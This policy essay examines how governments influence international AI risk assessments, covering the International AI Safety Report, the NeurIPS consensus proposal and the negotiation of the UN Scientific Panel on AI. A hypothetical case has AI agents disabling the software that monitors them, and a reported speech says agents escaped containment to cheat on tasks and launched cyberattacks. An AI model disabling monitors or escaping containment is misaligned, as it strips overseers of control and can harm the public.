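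As a safeguard, the plan would let each working group publish its report as a preliminary draft as soon as its members approved it, before the council voted on the annual report. Anyone could then compare the two and see what governments had changed. But voting also weakens the case for involving governments, because a state that has lost a vote has little sense of ownership of the report. If the council outvoted the countries where companies build the most advanced AI, it would finish its report on time but without the agreement of the states whose cooperation it most needed.

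### Leaving it to researchers

At the opposite extreme, governments would have no role. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) would give the job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani argues that the Safety Report already gathers evidence well, but that no established body forms a scientific consensus about the evidence for AI policy. NeurIPS could start with a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates, with surveys before and after the conference to measure how far researchers agree.

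The proposed subjects are practical, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and what they cost, or how a law should identify the models it covers. Governments often set a threshold for the computing power used in training, but experts dispute how well computing power tracks risk. Researchers could agree on such questions without settling whether AI might escape human control, and their agreement would be useful to regulators. Bommasani also argues that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it, and that climate scientists disagreed vehemently before years of work produced a consensus.

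Industry influence is the most obvious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that companies employ many NeurIPS attendees, are represented among the conference's leaders and provide much of its funding, but thinks NeurIPS can manage this roughly as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. This problem is harder, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, while much of the field has a stake in whether advanced AI is regulated.

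Bommasani's model is the IPCC, where the paper credits member governments with helping to select experts, settle the scope and secure acceptance. By convention, governments that have endorsed the IPCC's summaries should not reopen their content in the climate talks. None of the NeurIPS pilots would reproduce this government role. Bommasani calls the process legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join, but a government might ask why it should accept the conclusions of a professional society it had no part in. Bommasani also concedes that seeking consensus can play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS would therefore be better suited to agreeing on tests than to warning about a catastrophe.

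In a brief for the UN University, Velasco and colleagues take a position between NeurIPS and an intergovernmental panel. They approve of the UN's choice of independent experts for AI, who can "diagnose" problems without recommending policy. They want these experts to produce findings that policymakers can apply directly, and to draw on social science, local knowledge and industry, with protection against conflicts of interest. They also suggest supplementing full reviews with short, targeted evaluations.

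Their main historical claim, that separating assessment from regulation protects credibility, does not settle how involved governments should be in the assessment. UNSCEAR and the IPCC both leave regulation to others, but they give governments very different powers over the text of their reports. The claim supports having two bodies, and it applies equally to Ho and colleagues' commission and to Pouget and colleagues' UN report. Choosing between those designs requires evidence about what happens when governments use such powers.

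Velasco and colleagues also describe a failure that neither approach would necessarily have prevented. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science. In their reports, they criticised industrial agriculture and advocated agroecology, which applies ecological principles to farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment, which the brief attributes to differing economic interests and entrenched policy positions. The assessment was probably also easier to dismiss as political because it advocated a particular kind of farming. Countries where the AI industry is based could likewise reject a report that threatened the industry.

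### One disputed finding under each design

The four most detailed designs differ at all five points where governments can touch an assessment.

| Point of contact | Pouget and colleagues: UN report | Pouget and colleagues: expert report | Morse and colleagues: UN panel | Bommasani: NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the questions | Member states negotiate the scope | Experts, with governments perhaps endorsing the scope | Resolution sets four subjects; experts choose extra topics | Researchers |
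| Choosing the experts | Left open, with the IPCC as the model | Left open, but they must be independent | Secretary-General proposes; council of states approves | Researchers |
| Approving the text | Governments and scientists | Experts | Council, by two-thirds if necessary | Researchers |
| Recommending | No | No | Not specified | Technical advice, such as which tests to trust |
| Receiving the results | Governments, every few years | Public and the UN, at least yearly | Global Dialogue, yearly | Conference session, with no formal channel to governments |

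To see what these differences mean in practice, suppose testers find that the most capable AI agents sometimes disable the software monitoring them when it gets in the way of a task. Many experts conclude that developers could lose control of such a system within five years, while others think this very unlikely. Country A, home to several leading developers, wants the warning about loss of control removed because it expects other states to use it to demand limits on AI training.

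Ho and colleagues' buffer would prevent Country A from editing the report, but if states nominated the experts, Country A could put forward respected sceptics. The commission might then fail to agree on the five-year warning. The test result would probably stay in the report, since other laboratories could repeat the experiment. If the commission used line-by-line approval instead, the authors could stop Country A from inserting a false reassurance in the summary, but Country A could still refuse to approve the warning.

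Under Pouget and colleagues' plan, the experts could publish the test result, the warning and the sceptics' reasons in their report within a year. Country A could dismiss the report as the opinion of some academics and argue that states should wait for the UN report before acting. Several years later, Country A would help negotiate the UN report, and would probably accept the test result but weaken the warning. Other governments would then have a statement that Country A had approved and would find hard to disown, but it would be weaker than the experts' report.

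Morse and colleagues' council would let Country A record an objection in a footnote but not veto the warning. Country A would need 26 allies to change the warning, and it might find them among governments that feared losing access to cheap AI. With only 13 allies, it could still threaten to block the whole report. If it had fewer, the warning would appear with its objection underneath. The footnote would show negotiators where Country A stood, but it would also give Country A a ready-made reason to ignore the finding.

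At NeurIPS, Country A could not vote or add a footnote. Researchers might agree that the monitoring test was sound, and a survey could show how much they disagreed about the five-year warning. This would describe the field accurately, but no government would have to respond to it. Some of the researchers would also work for Country A's companies.

Country A's objection would be easier to assess if the report gave the reasoning behind the warning. Jackson and colleagues recommend that modellers record the assumptions behind each estimate, the evidence for them and how confident they are. For example, a report could then show that the experts disagreed mainly about how quickly developers would notice that an agent had disabled its monitor. Country A would have to dispute that assumption rather than just call the warning alarmist. Modellers could do this with or without government approval,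 but it would not settle the question if nobody had good evidence about the assumption.

Country A could also influence the report before anyone began writing, by discouraging its companies from sharing information with the experts. Those companies would hold most of the information about how their agents behave in everyday use, and none of these designs would give the experts power to demand it. The experts could ask companies to cooperate, rely on an intermediary, or use only what companies and outside researchers had already published.

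## The International AI Safety Report: experts write, governments comment

Pouget and colleagues wanted their fast expert report to build on one that governments had already agreed to support. At the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the countries present backed an "international, independent and inclusive" review of the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. The review became the International AI Safety Report, or Safety Report. Experts write it, and governments can comment on the drafts but cannot block them.

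### From Bletchley to the second edition

The UK government published the project's rules in February 2024 and said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired them. Like IPCC authors, the writers review existing research, but the UK did not copy the IPCC's plenary or its line-by-line approval. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) call for an open process, except where governments need to protect confidential or classified information.

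| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | General-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task |
| January 2025 | First report | The same, in a full review |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second report | Risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |

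The first full report came out shortly before the international AI summit in Paris, and the second shortly before the one in Delhi. The team added the key updates because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The team published the two updates six weeks apart, which would hardly have been possible if 30 governments had needed to agree on the wording.

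No further update appears to have followed the second report, which covers research published before December 2025. That report concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that companies' AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). A negotiator relying on the Safety Report would not have learned of these incidents, though they don't refute its February finding, since people may well have regained control.

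### Who controls the text

Governments had the most influence at the start. They chose the broad subject at Bletchley, and their nominees then helped define it. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), thanks an Expert Advisory Panel for first shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft. The EU, the UN and thirty countries that the UK had invited to Bletchley each nominated a member, and the OECD joined later. Brazil, Chile and South Korea chose academics, the United States, France and Turkey chose officials, and Japan chose someone from Sony.

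Governments nominate these advisers but not the writers. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most worked at universities, research institutes or think tanks, and none listed a major AI developer as an employer. One of the writers was Bommasani, who later made the NeurIPS proposal. But the UK government made the most important appointment when it picked Bengio as chair, because the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

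The UK also supplies much of the staff. Nine members of the second edition's secretariat worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio is scientific adviser. A similar arrangement at the IPCC gave host institutions strong influence over the reports. The Safety Report's secretariat is meant to provide only operational support, but it is close to both the chair and the government that appointed him.

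Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, which includes senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider all the comments and use them "where appropriate". Governments therefore have no more formal power over the wording than these companies, whose products the report assesses.

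Outsiders can't easily tell how much informal power either group has. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, but the second Safety Report only names the organisations that reviewed it, so readers can't see whether a ministry or a company asked for a change and got it. This is a significant gap for a project whose rules call for openness.

Official descriptions of the advisory panel's job have also varied. A UK government web page for the interim report said the panel had overseen the work. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers had full discretion over the content. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel's membership, its job also includes sharing and promoting the findings in members' own countries. The design depends on governments feeling some ownership of a text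 that their nominees have read and discussed but not approved.

Without an approval session, the writers also have to decide how to report disagreement. The interim report had a section headed "Differing views", but the second edition does not. In its conclusion, the second edition notes that contributors disagree about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. It does not identify who holds which view, so a government would have to ask to find out whether its own nominee had objected.

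### Describing safeguards without endorsing them

The second edition "does not make specific policy recommendations", but a third of it covers ways to manage risk. Three passages from that part show how the writers separate discussing such measures from recommending them.

One deals with if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Bengio and colleagues compare the published frameworks in which companies make such promises. Under its framework, Meta would withhold a model it rates as high-risk and stop developing one it rates as critical. Amazon would hold back a dangerous model until it has appropriate safeguards.

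The writers then give reasons to doubt the frameworks. The frameworks leave out some prominent risks, such as unlawful surveillance, and typically lack the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. Bengio and colleagues call their discussion "descriptive". That is accurate here, because governments could cite the passage either as a reason to write the commitments into law or as a reason not to rely on them.

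According to a passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, removing harmful examples from a model's training data can be ten times as effective at preventing malicious retraining as adding defences afterwards, though the model may also lose useful abilities. This claim is of the middle kind, like "requiring X would cut risk at cost Z". It ranks one safeguard above another without recommending either, and leaves readers to decide how much the lost abilities matter.

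The same section later plainly prescribes action, although the report's conclusion says the report is "not prescriptive about what should be done". To avoid catastrophic harm, the section says, "developers of open-weight models should not release models without evaluating risks", and they should do extra testing because others can remove the safeguards. Few experts would dispute this advice, and it may not count as a policy recommendation because it is addressed to companies. It also leaves open how much testing is enough and whether a university laboratory could afford it.

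At an IPCC approval session, a delegate would probably have challenged that "should". China, whose companies are among the main suppliers of open-weight models, had a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel who could only comment. Governments have used line-by-line approval to remove inconvenient findings from IPCC summaries, but they also use it to enforce the rule against prescribing policy. The Safety Report relies on its writers and reviewers to notice their own lapses.

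Although the writers have full control over the text, readers can also turn its descriptions into advice. In a foreword to the second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised if-then commitments as a practical way "to reduce high-impact failures", although the chapter calls the effectiveness of the companies' frameworks uncertain. The law firm Lewis Silkin told clients in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that the first edition "calls for urgent and adaptable action by policymakers".

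### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

The second edition contains a good example of each mistake. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, so these rules may miss capable systems. Waiting is risky with open-weight models because nobody can recall every copy after release, so if a model later proves dangerous, the government has already lost its best chance to act.

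In principle, the dilemma favours neither acting early nor waiting. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm each would do and how easily a government could correct it, and the International AI Safety Report does not try to settle this. Its wording is less balanced, however. The executive summary contrasts "ineffective interventions" with "potentially serious negative impacts", which makes acting early sound like the smaller mistake. Other passages add that early action could be harmful, but the introduction to the risk-management chapter mentions only the danger of waiting. None of these passages describes what people might lose if a premature rule delayed a useful medical or educational product.

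The UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, has since put forward a more one-sided version. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Panel warned in its press release that governments may get clear evidence only when they can no longer use it. The release, as Xinhua reports it, does not mention the opposite danger.

The dilemma also tends to favour policies that produce better evidence sooner. A government that fears both mistakes can, for example, require companies to report incidents or disclose their safety tests. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the EU and the United States have begun to take such measures. These are cheaper and easier to reverse than a ban, but they are still early action, and a reader who accepts the dilemma will find it hard to oppose them. Naming the dilemma therefore modestly favours early action, more through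 emphasis than through the idea itself.

A sceptical government may suspect a stronger bias because Bengio, who chairs the report, also campaigns in his own name for action on AI risk. The summary of his Security Council speech ends with "We must act now". The Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. That is fair for a report written by a large team, but readers still have to trust that Bengio can keep the two roles apart. Government approval of the text would have given readers another check.

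### Why the second edition covers less

The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as the dangers of the most advanced systems. The second leaves out those four subjects and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

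Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for narrowing the report. The evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific evidence is scarcest, so a careful review should help policymakers most there. A narrower report would also complement the UN Panel, which covers a much wider subject. The result is close to the pair of reports that Pouget and colleagues had recommended.

This choice made the Safety Report more useful to officials who work on advanced AI, and perhaps less useful to others. In his foreword, Vaishnaw wrote that for India and other developing countries, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential. A government with those priorities must now find much of the information it wants elsewhere.

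The new focus also means the writers cover subjects where they have less evidence and need more judgement. The second edition includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. Pouget and colleagues wanted governments to have no part in drafting this sort of material. A state that expected to gain from rapid progress, or feared it, would have had a motive to bargain over which scenario looked most likely. The writers could present all four as plausible without negotiating over them.

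### The United States declines to back the second edition

A US Commerce Department official sat on the advisory panel for the interim report, and the first edition also named the department. The panel still had 30 countries in November 2025, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025). The second edition lists 29, with only the United States missing. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version.

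The government did not explain why. It may have objected to the content, or it may simply have been withdrawing from international commitments, as it had from the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. If it objected to particular findings, nobody outside the process knows which ones, because the comments are not in the report.

The team published the second edition on 3 February 2026 anyway. The writers did not need the United States to agree, whereas at the IPCC a strong US objection could have held up approval. American academics still helped write the report, American companies reviewed it, and China stayed on the panel.

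Without the backing of the United States, the report has a weaker claim to be a shared account. US developers produced almost two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024, according to figures in the second edition, so an agreement to limit the most advanced systems would achieve little without the country. Its negotiators can now say that they never accepted the evidence. They could have said much the same after backing the report, because backing it does not mean approving the text, but doing so would have been more awkward.

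This was also a fairly mild test of the report's independence, because the United States withdrew its name but did not control the money, the staff or the choice of chair. The UK controls these, or at least provides and pays for much of what the project needs. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a suitable long-term international home, and a year later the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute. A British government that disliked the findings would have no right to change the text, but it could stop supporting the next edition.

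### Who has used the report

Some governments have done the advisory panel's second job. Australia's industry department, for example, carries the second edition on its website. Its page, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu, and the Australian organisations that contributed. This shows that officials think the report is worth circulating, but not that it has changed any decision.

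The clearest sign of the Safety Report's influence comes from research. Scientists who met in Singapore in 2025 drew up a list of priorities for AI safety research, which a steering committee and conference participants revised the following year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes itself as a synthesis of proposals from the Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies took part, along with representatives of governments and civil society. But the list guides researchers rather than treaty negotiators, and it is not independent of the Safety Report. Bengio sat on its steering committee, and the second Safety Report cites the 2025 version of the list.

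The report's influence on law is harder to establish. The second edition describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's law on frontier AI and South Korea's framework act, all of which require or encourage practices that the report discusses. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because lawmakers and the report's writers drew on the same research and company frameworks. Showing influence would require finding officials who changed a draft law because of something they read in the report.

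The evidence from summits is similar. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) said the findings would inform discussions at the Delhi summit, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expected organisers to showcase the report there. These are statements of intent from people with a stake in the project, but they show that the results reached a meeting of governments on time. The IPCC's next assessment may not be ready in time for the global stocktake.

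There is also some evidence of failure in international rule-making. *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of negotiations on AI safety brought no progress"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, covers an assessment by AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI. AI100 thinks rules on AI risk will be possible only if the United States and China cooperate. But the lack of an agreement is weak evidence that nobody used the Safety Report, because the first full edition appeared less than two years ago and a report can inform governments that still refuse to make a deal.

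No treaty body or standing conference is required to receive the Safety Report. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the UN Panel prepared the scientific report for the first Global Dialogue, where all 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July 2026. The Panel's "evidence challenge" closely resembles the Safety Report's dilemma, which suggests that some of the Safety Report's thinking reached the UN through the Panel. But Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so he could have brought the idea himself.

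## Negotiating the UN scientific panel on AI

The UK set up the Safety Report largely on its own terms, but the UN Panel needed the agreement of 193 governments. In September 2024 they decided in the Global Digital Compact to create the Panel and the Global Dialogue, but left most of the design for later. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, led the talks on the design from January to August 2025 and wrote the drafts. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists twelve meetings with member states. The hardest question was whether governments should have a standing body of their own to guide the Panel. The drafts moved towards creating one until May, but the ambassadors dropped the idea in June.

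### What governments wanted

The G77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, began by calling for "a governance model akin to the IPCC" in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February. Government representatives would form a plenary, and states would elect a bureau. Independent scientists would make up the working groups, with nomination and review similar to the IPCC's.

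Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, later described its aim more modestly in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes that the bloc wanted a greater part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. He may be describing a later stage of the talks, since the plenary in the May draft was much weaker than the IPCC's.

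In March the G77 said the Panel needed to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility", and that this required defined roles for both states and scientists. It also wanted fair geographical representation at every level. Oweke adds that governments trust institutions that respond to their priorities and reflect different national circumstances. A health ministry in a poor country, for example, may worry less about the most advanced models than about whether a diagnostic tool trained on European patients will work on its own patients.

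According to Oweke, developed countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". He was negotiating against them, but their own statements are consistent with his account. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Denmark, speaking for the EU when the Assembly adopted the resolution, said the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania wanted civil society, scientists and companies to take part in both the Panel and the Dialogue, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Baltic States* (2025). The EU later called the Panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy". Developing countries also appealed to legitimacy, but they expected it to come from governments' participation rather than, as the EU did, from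 their absence.

Self-interest probably mattered too. In a plenary with one vote per state, the G77's 134 members would have held more than two-thirds of the 193 votes. Developed countries had an obvious reason to resist such a plenary, regardless of their views on science. They also have many of the best-known AI researchers, so a panel chosen purely on expertise would tend to suit them.

Iran, a member of the G77, went further than the bloc and declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (quoted in Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*). Rahimi-Midani writes that other governments quietly agreed, but does not name them. Iran's position has some logic, since whoever picks the experts can influence a report without editing its text. But a government that controlled its nominee's seat could also pressure that expert.

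Governments agreed more easily on keeping other parties out. Oweke reports wide support for protecting the Panel from large technology companies, which fund much AI research. Governments also wanted to protect it from UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money and sometimes lobby governments to strengthen their position. The March draft named three UN bodies that would help run the secretariat. The June drafts removed the names and barred UN employees from sitting on the Panel.

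### From two committees to a Plenary on AI

The first document to come out of the talks, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (28 February 2025), proposed a panel of "independent experts selected based on scientific merit and rigor, impartiality and expertise". A selection committee would oversee an open nomination process. Governments would have no plenary, but the Global Dialogue could suggest subjects for the Panel to assess. The G77 wanted states to elect the bureau themselves, so it "strongly" rejected the selection committee.

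The zero draft of 19 March, the first full text, proposed two committees as a compromise. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of twenty, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of forty, dividing the seats equally among the UN's regional groups. Members of both would serve "in their personal capacity", so even the elected members would not be delegates. The Expert Committee would "oversee all outputs from the Panel", define research areas and set up working groups. The Advisory Committee would only "contribute to the Panel's outputs led by the Expert Committee". The members elected by states, two-thirds of the total, would therefore have had little control over the work. Morse and colleagues based their proposal on this draft but replaced the Advisory Committee with a council of states.

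Business groups liked the small Expert Committee. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) praised it as agile enough to keep up with the technology and asked for the Panel to include scientists from companies. It also wanted a clear statement that the Panel would not do new research. The G77, by contrast, had asked for the Panel to have the power to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. The next draft limited the Panel to existing research. This limit keeps the job manageable for forty part-time experts, but where researchers have barely studied how AI affects a region, the Panel can do little more than report the gap.

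After five readings of the zero draft, the co-facilitators issued a first revision on 15 May that proposed a separate body for states. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes a "Plenary on AI" that would operate under the General Assembly and meet twice a year. The plenary would elect ten of the twenty members of an Independent Appointment Committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. The committee would choose the Panel's forty experts. The Panel would report to the plenary, which would "discuss the work of the Panel and provide input to the Panel".

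This was the closest the talks came to the IPCC's structure, but CADE's summary does not mention any power for the plenary to approve a report. States would have been two steps away from choosing an expert and could have commented on the work without controlling it. Developed countries evidently still considered this too much state involvement. A body that meets twice a year to give "input" can pressure authors without any formal power, and governments could have tried to widen its powers later.

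### How the plenary disappeared

Under the UN General Assembly draft of 4 June, the Secretary-General would run an open call and recommend "a closed list of forty members" for the Assembly to appoint. The draft had no plenary or appointment committee. The Panel would update the Assembly once a year "to hear views". In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) described their new wording as "bridging proposals" where states disagreed.

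The same draft introduced the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" for the Panel's annual report. Developing countries had wanted the Panel to identify gaps in AI governance as well as assess opportunities and risks. Governance was now missing from the Panel's list of subjects, and the Panel could not tell states how to fill any gap it found. The timing makes sense, because a written ban on advice became more valuable to governments once they had lost the body through which they might have objected to unwelcome advice. No published account shows who proposed the phrase.

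Both critics and supporters of state control were dissatisfied. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, called the new appointment process "more state-centric" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), because outsiders had lost the committee that might have checked the choices of governments and the Secretary-General. It also reported that the G77, which wanted arrangements to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, could not support the draft.

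The UN General Assembly draft of 24 June met some of these demands. It added a paragraph on helping countries to build AI skills and computing capacity, and allowed the Panel to update the Assembly up to twice a year. It also dropped the word "closed" from the description of the Secretary-General's list. At the adoption in August, the G77 said its first priority had been capacity-building. That may explain why it accepted a panel without a plenary, although the drafts do not prove that anyone traded one for the other.

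The negotiations removed military AI from the Panel's remit in three stages. The draft of 4 June only recalled that the Compact concerned "the non-military domain". The draft of 24 June specified that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". In July the co-facilitators extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", which ruled out the argument that the experts could study military AI even though the resolution did not cover it. Global Partners Digital objected that many systems have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software could help a bank, a criminal or an army, and the resolution does not explain how far the Panel may discuss such systems.

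On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández sent out a fourth revision under the silence procedure, in which delegations accept a text by not objecting before a deadline. Delegations had until 1 p.m. the next day. At least one delegation probably objected, since the document list reproduced in *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, and the final wording differs from the July text.

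The most telling difference concerns nominations. Under the June drafts, the Secretary-General was to give due consideration to nominations from member states "and other nominations". The July UN General Assembly draft mentioned neither. The final text restored "due consideration to nominations from Member States" but not the reference to other nominations. Anyone can still apply through the open call, but only governments' candidates are entitled to special attention. The final text also restored a limit of two members per nationality, which the July draft had dropped.

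| Text (2025) | Who would choose the experts | Governments' regular contact with the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Selection committee oversees nominations | Suggestions through the Dialogue |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Suggestions through the Dialogue's co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | Committee of 20, half of it elected by states | Plenary on AI, twice a year |
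| Second revision, 4 June | Assembly appoints from a "closed list" | Assembly session, once a year |
| Third and fourth revisions, 24 June and 17 July | Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list | Assembly session, up to twice a year |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The same, with due consideration to states' nominations | Assembly session, up to twice a year |

### What the resolution settles

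The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August. States kept a role in choosing the forty experts. They may nominate candidates, the Secretary-General decides which names go on the list, and the Assembly makes the appointments. The resolution does not specify whether the Assembly may remove one name and appoint the rest. In February 2026, the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government that objected to one expert would have had to vote against all forty.

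Every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Disclosure was compulsory in March, but the draft of 4 June only "encourages" it, and the co-facilitators did not restore the word "requires" until 24 June. The resolution also limits the Panel to two members with the same affiliation, so one company cannot fill several seats. It does not provide for publishing the disclosures or for handling members' conflicts of interest, whereas the ozone treaty's technology panel has rules for excluding a member from an area of work.

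When the co-chairs update the Assembly, governments can praise a line of work or complain about a missing subject, but they cannot order a change. Formally, they have less influence than IPCC reviewers.

### A Dialogue with little to negotiate

The Panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue, whose format is a compromise. The G77 wanted two tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and another for technical and ethical discussion with researchers, companies and civil society. The resolution instead provides for one plenary open to everyone, with a high-level segment for governments and thematic discussions. The yearly sessions alternate between Geneva and New York and take place alongside existing UN events.

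The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source software, and whether different countries' rules can work together. For the first Dialogue, in July 2026, the programme in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* scheduled an hour for the Panel's presentation, just before the governments' segment. Ministers could hear the findings before they spoke, but those who had not read the report beforehand had no time to have their own experts study the findings.

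The March and May drafts also required the Dialogue's co-chairs to tell the Panel about suggestions relevant to its work. The June draft dropped this requirement along with the plenary, and the final text does not restore it. Unlike the climate convention, the Dialogue has no procedure for requesting a report, so governments that want the Panel to study something must raise it at the Assembly sessions or persuade the experts informally.

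The drafts also differed over what the Dialogue should produce.

- In May, the co-chairs were to consult on a declaration for the Assembly to adopt.
- On 4 June, governments would only add a chapter on AI to their review of the Global Digital Compact.
- On 24 June, they would prepare a separate resolution on AI governance.
- In July, they would hold "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration reflecting common understandings".

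Under the final text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings". The G77 had asked for a clear outcome. ICC preferred a meeting for exchanging experience that would not become "drawn into negotiations over wording of text", and Global Partners Digital opposed purely state-negotiated outcomes because they would exclude everyone else. The final wording is vaguer than the G77's request and closer to what ICC and Global Partners Digital wanted. It also means that the UN had barely started the rule-making process from which it separated its scientists, so governments have less reason to dispute a finding than climate negotiators do.

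### Leaving the rules of procedure to the experts

At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary of states adopts the rules for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts and approving reports. Resolution 79/325 contains almost none of these rules, and after negotiators dropped the plenary, no standing body of governments was left to write them. Oweke gives two reasons for the gap. Governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles, so they adopted a "vague" resolution out of "political expediency". They also thought the experts, rather than UN officials, should decide working procedures.

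Governments therefore omitted the review rules partly because they could not agree and partly by choice, which probably made the Panel more independent than a detailed text would have. If governments had written the rules, developing countries could have asked again for an official review stage, and developed countries would have had to resist it again. Instead, governments let the experts decide whether to show them a draft, vote on disputed findings and publish dissenting views. Governments have no right to approve the report, but the Panel is free to invite their comments.

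Governments agreed to receive the Panel's reports without knowing how anyone would check them. A government can challenge an IPCC finding by showing that its authors broke a written rule, but in August 2025 the Panel had no such rules. When the Assembly appointed the members, the UK asked them to "agree between themselves" on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the result, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In June 2026 the EU was still asking what mechanisms the Panel used to manage conflicts of interest (EEAS's *EU Statement*). Both had favoured an independent Panel, and they now wanted its members to show that they could govern themselves.

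The Panel's funding is also unsettled. The Secretary-General must provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", so the Panel has no budget of its own. It depends on voluntary contributions from states, foundations and companies for anything more. The G77 had asked for transparency about funding, and the resolution requires these contributions to be public. Disclosure would help outsiders notice if an AI company or one government became the main donor, but would not prevent it. This is an odd gap, given how keen governments were to protect the Panel from the industry.

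### The power to renew

Governments still have one strong power, because under the resolution's last paragraph the Assembly may consider and decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue" when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. That review will take place during the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Earlier drafts had required only that the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed". The G77 had opposed any such review in March and later asked for continuity "under a strong intergovernmental framework". The clause therefore gives the group a chance to bring back the plenary, but also puts at risk the continuity it wanted.

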